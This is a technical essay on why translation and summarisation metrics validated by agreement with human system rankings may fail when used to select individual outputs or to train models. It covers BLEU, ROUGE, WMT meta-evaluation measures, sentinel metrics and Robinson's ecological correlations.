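# Using metrics validated on system rankings to select and train on individual outputs

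## What it means to validate a metric on system rankings

An automatic metric is a program that scores machine-generated text, such as a translation or a summary. Developers use metrics because human judges are slow and expensive. To decide whether to trust a metric, they usually average its scores over many texts from each system and check whether the averages rank the systems in the same order as human judges would. Many developers then use the same metric for a different purpose, to choose between individual texts or to train a model to write texts that score higher.

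A translation metric might be validated on twenty systems that each translate the same thousand sentences. Professional translators grade the translations, and the metric passes if its average scores put the systems in almost the same order as the professionals' grades. A developer might then have one system write twenty drafts of a single sentence and keep the draft with the highest metric score. Although both tasks involve ranking twenty things, each system's average combines a thousand scores, so errors on individual sentences can cancel out. Each draft has only one score, and two drafts may differ by only a word or two.

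Both jobs are routine in 2026. Cohere, a developer of language models, evaluated its new translation model in *North Small Translate* (2026) with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded translations for adequacy and fluency, and Cohere averaged the two grades. To justify the choice, Cohere cited the previous year's results from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which compares translation metrics every year. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in WMT's 2026 translation competition that uses LLM judges for the other job, selecting individual outputs. The system generates a pool of candidate translations for each source segment (a sentence or short passage), and the judges compare the candidates two at a time and vote for the best.

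Cohere cited *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), which found that large language models ranked systems well, but that baseline metrics that compare a translation with a human reference did better on individual segments. This supports Cohere's choice, because Cohere wanted to compare systems. It gives much less support to Wu and colleagues, who were choosing among individual drafts. They ran their own test on the previous year's benchmark, where pairwise voting clearly beat keeping the draft with the highest individual score. A reference-based metric would not have helped them, because no human translation is available when a system is choosing among its own drafts.

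### The standard procedure

A *system* is a model, or one configuration of a model, and an *input* is one task item, such as a source text, a document to summarise or a programming problem. To validate a metric, researchers run several systems on the same inputs and collect one *output* from each system for each input. People then judge the outputs, and their judgements stand for *target quality*, which is whatever the metric's user cares about. The metric is a *proxy*, an easily obtained score used in place of target quality.

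Next comes the averaging. If m(s, i) is the proxy's score for the output of system s on input i, and h(s, i) is the human score for the same output, then over N inputs each system gets two numbers:

M(s) = (1/N) Σᵢ m(s, i)

H(s) = (1/N) Σᵢ h(s, i)

The researchers then measure *system-level agreement*, which is how well the ordering of systems by M matches the ordering by H. *MetaMetrics* (2024) defines two common ways of expressing it: the correlation between the two columns of averages, and the percentage of system pairs that the metric and the human judges put in the same order. Both are calculated from the averages, which don't show which output was better on any particular input.

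WMT has compared translation metrics with human assessments in this way since 2008, according to *Remedy* (2025). Its most careful assessments use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which professional translators mark the individual errors in a translation. Cheaper schemes ask crowd workers for one overall grade between 0 and 100. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) analysed three language pairs from the 2024 exercise, each with 21 to 26 systems and 722 to 998 segments. Twenty-six systems make 325 pairs of systems, so a metric's system-level result for one language pair is based on a few hundred comparisons at most, even though thousands of scores went into the averages. WMT also reports agreement on single segments. For the current edition, WMT (2026) emphasises metrics that assess a translation in the context of its whole document, even when the scores attach to single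 words or segments.

One entry to that edition illustrates how much individual scores can change while the system ranking stays stable. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an LLM judge that goes over each translation in several passes, the last of which checks for consistency. Adding that last pass changed the scores of 2,726 out of 26,885 items, about one in ten, but hardly changed the ranking of systems. The FACET team had no human grades at that point, so nobody could tell which set of scores was more accurate. Comparing both versions with a human ranking of the systems would have given almost equal results, so it would not have shown a developer which version picks better drafts.

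### The original purpose of BLEU and ROUGE

In 2002, Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU, the metric that made this kind of validation familiar. BLEU counts the word sequences (n-grams) that a translation shares with one or more human reference translations. It limits the credit for repeated words and penalizes translations that are too short. The U stands for "understudy" because BLEU was meant to stand in for human judges when developers needed a quick answer. Papineni and colleagues tested it on Chinese-to-English translations from three programs and two human translators, and compared BLEU's scores for the five with people's ratings.

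*BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation* attributes the metric's strength to averaging over a whole test corpus, where its errors on individual sentences are expected to cancel out. The paper summarizes this as "quantity leads to quality" and does not claim that BLEU will reproduce the human judgment of each sentence.

Two years later Chin-Yew Lin offered ROUGE for summaries. It is a family of measures, and the simplest member, ROUGE-N, is the share of the reference summaries' n-grams that also turn up in the summary under test:

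ROUGE-N = (matching n-grams) / (all n-grams in the reference summaries)

In 2004 Lin estimated in *Looking for a Few Good Metrics* that even a simple manual evaluation at the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a yearly comparison of summarisation systems, would take more than 3,000 hours of human work. For each unit of a reference summary, DUC's assessors marked every part of the system's summary that shared content with it and recorded how much of the unit those parts covered. Lin correlated each system's average coverage with its average ROUGE score. For 100-word summaries of single documents, with one reference each, the correlation for ROUGE-2 (two-word sequences) was 0.84 on the 2001 data and 0.99 on the 2002 data. The correlation also depended on the ROUGE variant. On ten-word summaries, it never exceeded 0.51 for ROUGE-9, which needs nine words in a row to match.

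Lin reasoned that a good measure should give a good summary a good score and a bad summary a bad one. That standard applies to single summaries, but he calculated the correlations from averages, and they could have been just as high if ROUGE had scored a great many individual summaries wrongly.

There were already signs that single summaries were hard to score. Lin cited an experiment in which Hans van Halteren and Simone Teufel collected 50 human summaries of one text. The summaries differed so much from one another that comparing a summary with a single reference was not enough to judge it. Human ratings were also inconsistent. When DUC assessors rated the same pair of texts again, on single-document summaries, they agreed with their earlier rating about 82% of the time. Averaging over many documents addressed both problems, and Lin's paper is largely about how many documents are needed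 for stable results.

Validating metrics on system rankings made sense for how the metrics were used at the time. Research groups wanted to know whether a new version of their system was better on average than the previous version or a competitor's system, and the validation evidence was also about average performance.

### Uses on single outputs

Researchers soon began training text generators to optimise the metrics directly, hoping to remove a mismatch between training and evaluation. A generator ordinarily learns by predicting the next word of a human-written text, but its developers then evaluate it with BLEU or ROUGE, which reward something different. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts this history and explains that the step looked natural because people design metrics to stand in for human judgement, so a metric ought to make a good training signal.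 Researchers have since developed several distinct uses for metrics inside these systems.

In *best-of-n selection*, a system generates n outputs for one input and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The model does not change, so all improvement must come from how well the proxy distinguishes between outputs for that input.

*Reranking* is similar to this and often goes by the same name. The system already has a list of candidates, usually ordered by the model's probability for each, and the proxy reorders the list before the top candidate goes to the user. Some developers combine the proxy's score with the model's probability.

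*Data filtering* happens before training. A developer scores a large collection of examples, such as sentences paired with their translations, and discards those below a threshold. The proxy's scores must be comparable across inputs, because the same threshold applies to easy and hard sentences.

To make *preference pairs*, a developer takes two outputs for the same input and lets the proxy label one as better. A model can then learn from many such pairs to favour the kind of output that won. Gehrmann notes that metrics commonly generate the training data for reward models in this fashion, and that researchers pay little attention to which metric did the labelling. (A *reward model* is a model that developers train, usually on human preferences, to give an output a numerical score.)

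In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes an output, the proxy's score serves as the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. After many rounds, the model may write text quite unlike any on which people checked the proxy. Early rewards for translation, image captioning and summarisation measured word overlap, as BLEU and ROUGE do, and Gehrmann reports that models learned to write non-fluent text that scored well. Learned metrics, which compare meaning, reduced this problem. They also made it regular practice to use evaluation metrics as training rewards. Researchers introduced one such metric, BLEURT, in 2020 and tested it in WMT's comparison of metrics that year. By 2021 others were trying it as a reward.

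Validation has only partly followed these changes. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) lists the level at which well-known metrics were first shown to agree with human judgments. BLEU and ROUGE were compared with people only on whole systems, while the papers on the later metrics METEOR and BERTScore also reported agreement on single segments. Newer metrics do not always come with finer evidence. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to judge chatbots' answers, was again supported by a correlation between rankings of whole systems. Even a segment-level correlation may mix outputs for different inputs, so it does not directly show how well a metric chooses among drafts of one sentence.

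### Validity belongs to a use

In educational testing, a score validated for one use needs further evidence to support another. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, most recently in 2014. The *Standards* define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. According to the *Standards*, the phrase "the validity of the test" is incorrect, because a test may serve one purpose well and another badly. For instance, evidence that a mathematics test places students in the right course does not show that a school can use the scores to decide who moves up a year or to evaluate teachers.

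Another example in the *Standards* is close to the case of metrics. A test that compares achievement between states can properly include material that some schools hardly teach, since policy makers may want to know about the neglected topics too. But a test that decides whether an individual student graduates should cover only what that student had the chance to learn. The two tests cover the same subject and may share many questions, but what counts as a good test depends on the decision. The *Standards* also require anyone who interprets a score for a use that nobody has validated to justify the new use, and to collect new evidence if necessary.

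These points apply to more than people taking exams. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) defines "score" broadly, as any summary of consistent performance, including measures of institutions and of the quality of artistic products. Messick held that both the meaning of a score and any action based on it need to be valid. He added that good general evidence about a measure may not show whether it is relevant and useful in a particular application. Some measurement theorists dislike this definition because it combines what a score means with whether a use of it is justified. A developer doesn't need to settle that dispute, because even if the two questions are separated, the developer still has to answer whether the use is justified.

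Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned the principle into a method, which is to write out the claims that lead from the score to the decision and then check how well the evidence supports each one. More ambitious claims need more support. Comparing systems relies mainly on the claim that a system with a clearly higher average score than another produces better outputs on average. Close agreement between metric and human rankings directly supports that claim, at least for systems like those in the study. Best-of-n selection relies on the claim that the top-scoring output for a given input is better than most of the other candidates. Filtering requires scores that mean the same thing from one input to the next. Training requires still more, because the metric must keep distinguishing good outputs from bad ones while the model learns to produce whatever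 scores highly.

A metric unrelated to quality would be unlikely to rank twenty systems in the same order as people do. Agreement with human rankings is therefore some evidence that the metric can also pick the better of two drafts, or safely train the model that writes them, but how strong is that evidence?

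## Choosing the measure of agreement that fits the use

A small example shows how weak that evidence can be. Three systems, A, B and C, each write one output for each of three inputs. On every input, human judges give A's output 3 points, B's 2 and C's 1. The metric's scores are less orderly:

| Input | Metric score of A | Metric score of B | Metric score of C | Top-scoring output | Human score of that output |
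|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 3 | A | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 | B | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | C | 1 |
| Average | 5 | 4.33 | 2.67 | | 2 |

The metric's averages put the three systems in the right order, so a developer who uses them to choose a system, and then keeps all of A's outputs, gets an average human score of 3. A developer who instead uses the metric to keep the top-scoring output on each input gets an average of 2, which is no better than picking at random.

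### Three groupings of the same scores

As before, m(s, i) and h(s, i) are the metric and human scores for system s on input i, M(s) and H(s) are the system averages, and N is the number of inputs. Let c be any correlation coefficient. The same table of scores then gives three different measures of agreement:

System-level agreement = c of M(s) and H(s), over all systems s

Within-input agreement = (1/N) Σᵢ [c of m(s, i) and h(s, i), over all systems s]

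Pooled agreement = c of m(s, i) and h(s, i), over all systems s and all inputs i at once

The coefficient is often Pearson's r, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, or Kendall's τ, which looks only at order. When there are no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs that the metric and the judges put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders.

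In the example, system-level τ is 1. On input 1 the metric orders two of the three pairs correctly, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Input 2 also gives 0.33. On input 3 the metric orders every pair wrongly, so τ is −1. Within-input agreement is the mean of these values, −0.11. Pooled agreement, using Pearson's r, is 0.37, but only because A's scores are higher than C's on average, which the system averages already showed. The pooled value could be mistaken for a modest ability to judge single outputs.

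Each grouping suits a different decision. System-level agreement matters for choosing between systems. Best-of-n selection, reranking and preference labelling all compare outputs for the same input, so they call for within-input agreement. Filtering compares outputs across inputs, so pooled agreement is relevant, though with a serious reservation explained next. A fourth grouping correlates scores over inputs separately for each system, then averages the correlations. It would suit someone who wants to find the worst outputs of a single deployed model. It is undefined in the example because each system's human scores never vary.

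Papers name these groupings inconsistently. Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton (2025), in *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too*, call the within-input average "sample-level". Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, call it "group-by-item", and Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, call it "input level". Gao and colleagues use the similar term "item level" for something else, the separate correlation per system. Papers on summarisation use "summary-level" both for the within-input average and for one correlation over all summaries. "Segment-level" is also ambiguous at WMT, where the organisers pooled all translations in 2021 and reported several groupings in 2022. A reader who sees one of these terms needs to check the formula, which some papers do not give.

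### Comparing systems whose averages are close

A plain correlation of average scores can mislead even when the goal is to compare systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) reports WMT results in which leading metrics had correlations with human judgements as high as 0.9 across a large group of systems. The correlation dropped markedly among only the best few systems, and was sometimes negative among the best four. Any metric can easily separate a few very bad systems from the rest, and including those systems can raise Pearson's r a great deal.

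WMT moved to pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric puts in the right order. This treats a narrow, possibly accidental lead the same as a decisive one. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, proposed soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which also compares how confident the two rankings are:

SPA = average over system pairs of (1 − |p_h − p_m|)

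Here p_h and p_m are p-values for the claim that the first system beats the second, computed from the human scores and the metric's scores respectively. To get each one, the researcher repeatedly shuffles the scores by randomly swapping the two systems' scores on each input. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles in which the difference between the systems is at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means the first system is clearly better, a value near 1 means it is clearly worse, and 0.5 means the scores don't show which is better.

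The three-system example has a pairwise accuracy of 1 but an SPA of 0.71. With three inputs, there are eight ways to swap two systems' scores. For A against B, the human scores give a p-value of 1/8 because A wins on every input. The metric's scores give 4/8 because A's lead comes from input 1 alone. The p-values differ by 3/8, so that pair contributes 0.625 instead of 1.

SPA also separates metrics better. Thompson and colleagues found that on the 2022 English–German data, pairwise accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 distinct scores, while SPA gave each metric a different score. WMT made SPA its official system-level measure in 2024 (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024, *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*). Gao, Sicilia and Shi object that p-values are neither effect sizes nor calibrated probabilities, and they regard SPA as a heuristic (2026, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*).

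SPA has the same limitation for selecting outputs as the measures it replaced. If the example's pattern of scores repeated over 300 inputs, A's lead under the metric would become statistically significant and SPA would rise above 0.99, but within-input agreement would still be −0.11.

### Metrics that never see the translation

Gao and colleagues compared twelve measures of agreement, combining four groupings with three correlation coefficients, on 32 metrics and 30 sets of human scores. They repeatedly split the inputs in half and checked whether both halves ranked the metrics alike. Pooled Pearson correlation gave the most consistent rankings and was also best at telling metrics apart. A researcher who wants a stable leaderboard might well choose it, but a stable measure can still measure something other than what the user needs.

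*Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with sentinel metrics, which are built to fail, so a high rank for one reveals a fault in the ranking method. The team trained three language-model-based scorers on past WMT data to predict human scores, and withheld essential information from each. The first received only the source sentence and the second only the human reference, so neither had the translation it was scoring. The third received only the translation, so it could assess fluency but not whether the meaning was right.

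The team then entered all three in WMT's 2023 comparison. These are some of the Pearson correlations for Chinese–English:

| Metric | Pooled | Within-input |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble (trained on human scores) | 0.650 | 0.421 |
| Sentinel that sees only the translation | 0.580 | 0.201 |
| Sentinel that sees only the source | 0.540 | 0.000 |
| GEMBA-MQM (prompts GPT-4) | 0.449 | 0.434 |
| COMET (trained on human scores) | 0.396 | 0.364 |
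| BLEU | 0.119 | 0.208 |

When agreement was computed over all translations pooled together, a sentinel scorer that was given only the source sentence beat COMET and the GPT-4 judge GEMBA-MQM. It had learned which sentences are hard to translate. Long sentences, for example, tend to get worse translations, so a scorer can predict lower human scores for them without using any translation. When only translations of the same sentence were compared, the sentinel gave them all the same score and its correlation fell to zero, while GEMBA-MQM rose from the middle of the ranking to joint first. Correlating separately for each system did not solve the problem, because that also compares translations of different sentences, and the sentinel still reached a correlation of 0.561.

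The result also cast doubt on some of the strongest real metrics. XCOMET-Ensemble's scores correlated more closely with those of the source-only sentinel (0.750) than with the human scores. It almost never scored translations longer than 400 characters above 0.9, although people had judged many of them perfect or nearly so. Perrella and colleagues acknowledge that the sentinels and these metrics have similar designs and training data, which probably explains part of the overlap. XCOMET-Ensemble also kept a high within-input correlation, so it had evidently learned more than how difficult each input was to translate. But its pooled correlation overstated how well it could compare two translations of the same sentence.

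Grouping by input also explained how the metric prismSrc could have a moderate pooled correlation in 2023 yet rank whole systems in roughly the reverse of the human order. Its within-input correlation on Chinese–English was only 0.078, so most of its pooled segment-level correlation had come from comparing different sentences.

Choosing a measure is harder for filtering. A filter with a fixed threshold needs a metric that recognises good translations in absolute terms, and Perrella and colleagues concede that grouping by input cannot test this. Sensitivity to sentence difficulty helps a filter remove bad translations, but it also leads the filter to discard good translations of long or difficult sentences, which may be the most useful examples for training. A developer validating a filter can use pooled agreement, but should also compare the metric with a source-only baseline and check whether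 the filter discards good translations of difficult sentences.

### Ties and coarse scores

Two outputs for the same input often have the same score, a problem that rarely affects system averages. In the 2022 English–German data, Deutsch and colleagues found that professional translators' error scores tied in 53% of within-input pairs. In most of these ties, neither translation contained an error. The formula for τ given above leaves out tied pairs, and the alternatives in use also had faults. Some were undefined when a metric gave every translation of a sentence the same score, so that sentence dropped out of the average. Giving equal scores on difficult inputs could therefore improve a metric's result. Rounding the scores of one leading metric, Metric-X, into a few broad bands raised its correlation considerably.

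Deutsch and colleagues proposed to count correct ties as successes:

Pairwise accuracy with ties = (C + T_both) / (all pairs)

C is again the number of pairs in the right order, and T_both is the number of pairs that both the metric and the judges tie. Metrics with finely graded scores would do badly on this measure because they almost never produce exact ties. COMET-22 tied 1.3% of the English–German pairs, while GPT-4, used as a metric, tied 69.6%.

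*Tie calibration* corrects for that. For each metric, a program tries every observed difference between two scores as a threshold, treats smaller differences as ties, and keeps the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. Metric-X's threshold on the English–German data was 0.04, so translations scoring 0.90 and 0.88 would count as tied, but translations scoring 0.90 and 0.80 would not. The threshold is a rough guide to how large a score difference must be to be meaningful on that dataset.

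A threshold for treating close metric scores as ties does not carry over well to other data. Human scores tied in 23% of pairs in the 2021 Chinese–English data and 41% in 2022, and a threshold chosen on one year did poorly on the other. A threshold also does not produce a ranking. If three drafts score 1, 2 and 3 and the threshold is 1, the first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the third still beats the first.

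Calibration can create ties between fine-grained scores but cannot break ties between coarse ones. If an LLM judge grades drafts from 1 to 5 and gives four drafts a 5, no threshold will show which of the four is best. Perrella and colleagues showed that this also affects how metrics rank. They added random amounts to GEMBA-MQM's coarse scores, too small to change the order of any two different scores, so the new version contained no more information about quality. On test data without human ties, it would have ranked second and the original second to last, because calibration could now adjust the number of ties. They recommend choosing the threshold on separate data, but found that this too can favour or penalise fine-grained scores, depending on whether ties are equally common in both sets.

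Accuracies of this kind also need a baseline. On the 2022 English–German data, a fake metric that called every pair a tie scored 0.534, against 0.605 for the best real metric. In the 2024 English–Spanish results in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, the source-only sentinel, which also ties every pair, scored 0.680, against 0.689 for the best metric.

For best-of-n selection, then, a headline accuracy with calibrated ties says little. Choosing between two equally good drafts costs nothing, whichever one the developer keeps. What matters is how often the metric finds the better draft when one really is better. Deutsch and colleagues define a suitable figure, the recall of correct rankings:

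Recall of correct rankings = C / (C + D + T_metric)

T_metric is the number of pairs that the metric scores as ties but the judges do not. Someone validating a selector should calculate it from the raw, uncalibrated scores and also report how often several drafts share the top score. Using raw scores matters because a metric can be better at recognising ties than at ordering the remaining pairs, as COMET-22 was at nearly every threshold.

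### Taking the size of differences into account

Counting pairs gives a trivial mistake the same weight as a serious one. Pearson's r accounts for the size of mistakes, but when it is calculated separately for each input, each calculation uses only as many points as there are systems. If all translations of a sentence are perfect except one with a trivial error, that translation becomes an extreme outlier and can determine the correlation for the sentence.

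*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* proposes Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP) as a remedy. It takes the difference in score between every two outputs for the same input, then calculates one correlation over the differences from all inputs:

PDP = r of [m(s, i) − m(t, i)] and [h(s, i) − h(t, i)], over all inputs i and all pairs of systems s, t

Each pair is counted in both directions, so the order of the systems doesn't matter. Ordinary pooled Pearson is mathematically equivalent to the same calculation with differences between outputs for different inputs included. PDP removes those differences, so a scorer gains nothing by knowing which inputs are difficult, while the sample stays large. On the 2024 English–German data, the source-only and reference-only sentinels placed 13th and 15th of 26 under pooled Pearson, but both scored zero under PDP.

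Other tests also favoured PDP over tie-calibrated accuracy. Translators graded the 2023 English–German translations two more times, and their new grades should rank above the metrics if human experts are the better judges. PDP ranked them first and second, whereas tie-calibrated accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth. PDP also tracked how serious errors were, while tie-calibrated accuracy depended more on how many there were. PDP's main weakness is that a single extreme score can distort it.

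The three-system example shows a different limitation, because PDP is 0.38 there even though keeping the top-scoring output did no better than chance. On input 1 the metric correctly puts A ahead by 6 and 7 points, and on input 3 it puts all the outputs in the wrong order, but by only 1 or 2 points. The wide margins dominate the correlation, but a developer who keeps the top draft gains nothing extra from them and loses quality even when the wrong draft leads by only one point. PDP fits better where the developer acts on the size of a difference, for example by replacing a model's first draft only when another scores much higher. For plain best-of-n selection, the most direct check is to compare the human scores of the chosen outputs with the average for random choice, as in the last column of the opening table.

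Score differences can also help people compare systems with fewer human judgements. In the procedure that Gao, Sicilia and Shi adapted for translation, people grade a small sample of inputs and the metric scores a much larger one. The estimated difference between two systems is

λ × (mean metric difference on the ungraded inputs) + mean of (human difference − λ × metric difference) on the graded inputs

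The second term corrects the metric's bias, and λ sets how much the estimate relies on the metric. When the team used GEMBA scores alone, without this correction, intervals that should have contained the true difference 95% of the time did so only about 30% of the time.

The Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio (PPSR) measures how much human work a metric saves in this procedure:

PPSR = average over system pairs s, t of {r of [m(s, i) − m(t, i)] and [h(s, i) − h(t, i)], over all inputs i}²

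A PPSR of 0.4 means that people can grade about 40% fewer inputs for the same precision, provided that ungraded inputs greatly outnumber graded ones. On the 2022 English–German data, 412 of 465 pairs of metrics differed significantly in PPSR, compared with 306 in SPA. PPSR is undefined in the three-system example because the difference between any two systems' human scores is the same on every input, which leaves no variation for a metric to remove.

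PPSR ranks metrics much as PDP does, but it cannot support a claim about selecting outputs because squaring the correlation removes its sign. A metric whose differences correlate at −0.6 with the human differences gets a PPSR of 0.36, just as it would at +0.6. The statistical procedure can use such a metric well by making λ negative, but a developer who kept its top-scoring drafts could systematically choose the worse ones.

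## Why a metric can rank systems well and outputs badly

The metric's mistakes in the three-system example followed a contrived pattern, but a metric with only ordinary random error can also rank systems well and pick outputs poorly.

### Averaging removes independent error

Suppose that an output's true quality h has two parts, and that the metric's score m adds an error:

h = q + u

m = h + e

Here q is the average quality of the system that wrote the output, u is how far this output's quality lies above or below that average, and e is the metric's error. Suppose their standard deviations are σ_q = 0.2, σ_u = 0.35 and σ_e = 1.0, and that errors on different outputs are independent. The standard deviation of the error is then nearly three times that of quality among one system's outputs.

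When a developer compares one system's drafts for one input, q is the same for all of them. The correlation between score and quality is

σ_u / √(σ_u² + σ_e²) = 0.35 / √(0.1225 + 1) = 0.33

When a researcher averages N outputs per system, positive and negative errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the average error falls to σ_e/√N. With 1,000 outputs that is about 0.03, while the systems still differ by 0.2. The system-level correlation is

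√[(σ_q² + σ_u²/N) / (σ_q² + σ_u²/N + σ_e²/N)] = 0.99

If all the parts are normally distributed, this metric orders about 95% of system pairs correctly but only 61% of draft pairs, where chance would give 50%. The example is not extreme, since COMET's within-input correlation for Chinese–English is 0.364.

The next table adds a much more precise metric, whose error has a standard deviation of 0.3.

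| Comparison | Correlation if σ_e = 1.0 | Correlation if σ_e = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems, 1 output each | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Systems, 10 outputs each | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Systems, 100 outputs each | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Systems, 1,000 outputs each | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| One system's drafts for one input | 0.33 | 0.76 |

With 1,000 outputs per system, the two metrics look almost equally good at ranking systems, but the second is far better at choosing drafts. A larger test set makes system-level agreement less informative about single outputs, because averaging over more outputs cancels more of the error in individual scores.

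Averaging does not remove an error that a system's outputs share, such as extra points for its style. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, measured the error that remains after averaging by resampling data from WMT's 2016–2019 comparisons, with 1,324 pairs of translation systems and over a thousand outputs per system. BLEU put 14.1% of the pairs in the wrong order, and they estimated that it would still get 12.7% wrong with an unlimited test set and perfectly reliable human rankings. For ROUGE, on 136 pairs of summarisation systems, the figures were 29.6% and 29.4%, so for both metrics almost all of the mistakes that remained after averaging were systematic.

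A systematic error in a system's scores can be harmless when choosing among that system's drafts. If a metric scores every draft half a point too high, it may rank the system wrongly, but the order of the drafts stays the same. A system-level study mainly tests for this kind of error, and averages out the errors that vary from draft to draft and lead to bad choices.

### Differences between inputs

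The model so far leaves out the difficulty of the input. System averages are not affected much by difficulty, because every system gets the same inputs. Pooled agreement is, and the law of total covariance shows by how much. The covariance of two scores is the average product of their distances from their means, and dividing it by both standard deviations gives Pearson's r. The law splits it into two parts:

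Cov(m, h) = Cov(m̄ᵢ, h̄ᵢ) + average over i of Covᵢ(m, h)

Here m̄ᵢ and h̄ᵢ are the average metric score and average quality of all outputs for input i, and Covᵢ is the covariance of score and quality across those outputs. The first term, the between-input part, is large when inputs with better outputs on average also have higher average scores. The second term, the within-input part, is large when the better outputs for the same input score higher.

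Only the within-input part matters for selection. Adding ten points to the score of every output for one input would change the between-input part, but the same output would still rank first. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) applies the law to best-of-n selection and shows that the same split holds when the labels are choices between two answers. In Landesberg's data, most of the variation in an LLM judge's scores was between prompts.

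In the running example, suppose that difficulty shifts the quality of all outputs for an input up or down with a standard deviation of 1.0, and shifts the metric's scores by the same amount. For one system's outputs, the between-input part of the covariance is 1.0 and the within-input part is 0.35², or 0.1225. Pooled correlation rises from 0.33 to 0.73, although the metric is no better at choosing a draft.

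Real metrics can show a similar drop when researchers remove the differences between inputs. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) reports rank correlations on WMT's 2023 English–German data. The learned metric xCOMET-XL scored 0.705 on pooled translations but 0.461 among translations of the same source, while BLEU rose from 0.190 to 0.303. Agrawal and colleagues connect BLEU's rise with its original use for comparing translations of the same source. The decomposition suggests a further reason. BLEU's score depends on how closely any translator would be likely to match the reference's wording, which varies from sentence to sentence for reasons unrelated to quality and so adds noise to comparisons between inputs.

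Metrics trained on human scores can learn difficulty from the source text, as the sentinel metrics showed. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) uses this ability to find hard sentences for test sets. Its trained predictor, which sees only the source, reached a correlation of 0.246 with human scores on the 2024 data, compared with 0.090 for GPT-4o judging difficulty from the same text. Pooled agreement may therefore overstate the quality of trained metrics more than that of prompted ones.

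### Robinson's ecological correlations

Sociologists met the gap between groups and individuals long before anyone built a translation metric. W. S. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, criticised colleagues who used correlations between areas to draw conclusions about the people living there. He called a correlation between group averages or percentages an ecological correlation, and calculated several from the 1930 United States census, for people aged ten and over:

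| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | States | Nine census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

For race, the correlation between divisions was more than four times the correlation between individuals. For foreign birth, even the sign was wrong. Immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the country, but they tended to settle in states where literacy was high. (In 2011 other researchers found an error in Robinson's state data and corrected the −0.526 to −0.46, which leaves his argument intact.)

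Robinson also gave an equation that connects the different correlations. Rearranged, it is

r = η_m η_h r_groups + √(1 − η_m²) √(1 − η_h²) r_within

where r is the correlation over all individuals, r_groups is the correlation between group averages, and r_within is the correlation inside groups. The squares of η_m and η_h are the shares of each variable's variance that lie between groups. This is the law of total covariance written in terms of correlations.

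When the groups are systems, r_groups is the system-level agreement, which is an ecological correlation. In the version of the running example without difficulty, systems account for about 25% of the variance in quality but only 3% of the variance in the metric's scores. The weight η_m η_h is therefore 0.09, so a system-level correlation of 0.99 adds only about 0.09 to the correlation over single outputs. The rest depends on r_within, which can't be computed from system averages.

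The warning is older than Robinson's paper. The 2011 blog post *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* quotes Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer, who trace the warning to a 1939 article by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike. The name "ecological fallacy" dates from 1958.

Simpson's paradox is a related problem in which a relationship that holds inside every group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Suppose two drafts for an easy input have quality 7 and 8, and the metric scores them 8 and 7. Two drafts for a hard input have quality 2 and 3, and the metric scores them 3 and 2. The metric scores the worse draft higher for both inputs, yet its correlation with quality across all four drafts is 0.92. A developer who relies on pooled agreement to select outputs risks this error, which is distinct from the ecological fallacy of relying on system rankings, where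 group averages stand in for individuals.

### A narrower range of quality

Validation data usually mix strong and weak systems, whereas selection compares drafts of nearly equal quality. This lowers the correlation even if the metric's errors stay the same size. If σ_h is the standard deviation of quality in whatever pool of outputs is being compared, and the error is independent, then

r / √(1 − r²) = σ_h / σ_e

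With σ_e at 1.0, the correlation is 0.71 for a pool with a quality spread of 1.0, 0.33 for a spread of 0.35, and 0.15 for a spread of 0.15. Statisticians call this drop in correlation from a narrower spread "range restriction".

Agrawal and colleagues tested for this by keeping only translations that professional translators judged free of major errors. Among such translations of the same source, xCOMET-XL's correlation fell from 0.461 to 0.250. The correlation fell for every metric they tested, and the best, GEMBA-MQM, reached only 0.368. Ties may explain part of the fall, since many of these translations contained no errors at all. Translations without major errors made up more than half of every dataset in the study, so a developer who selects among a good system's drafts will often be choosing between such translations.

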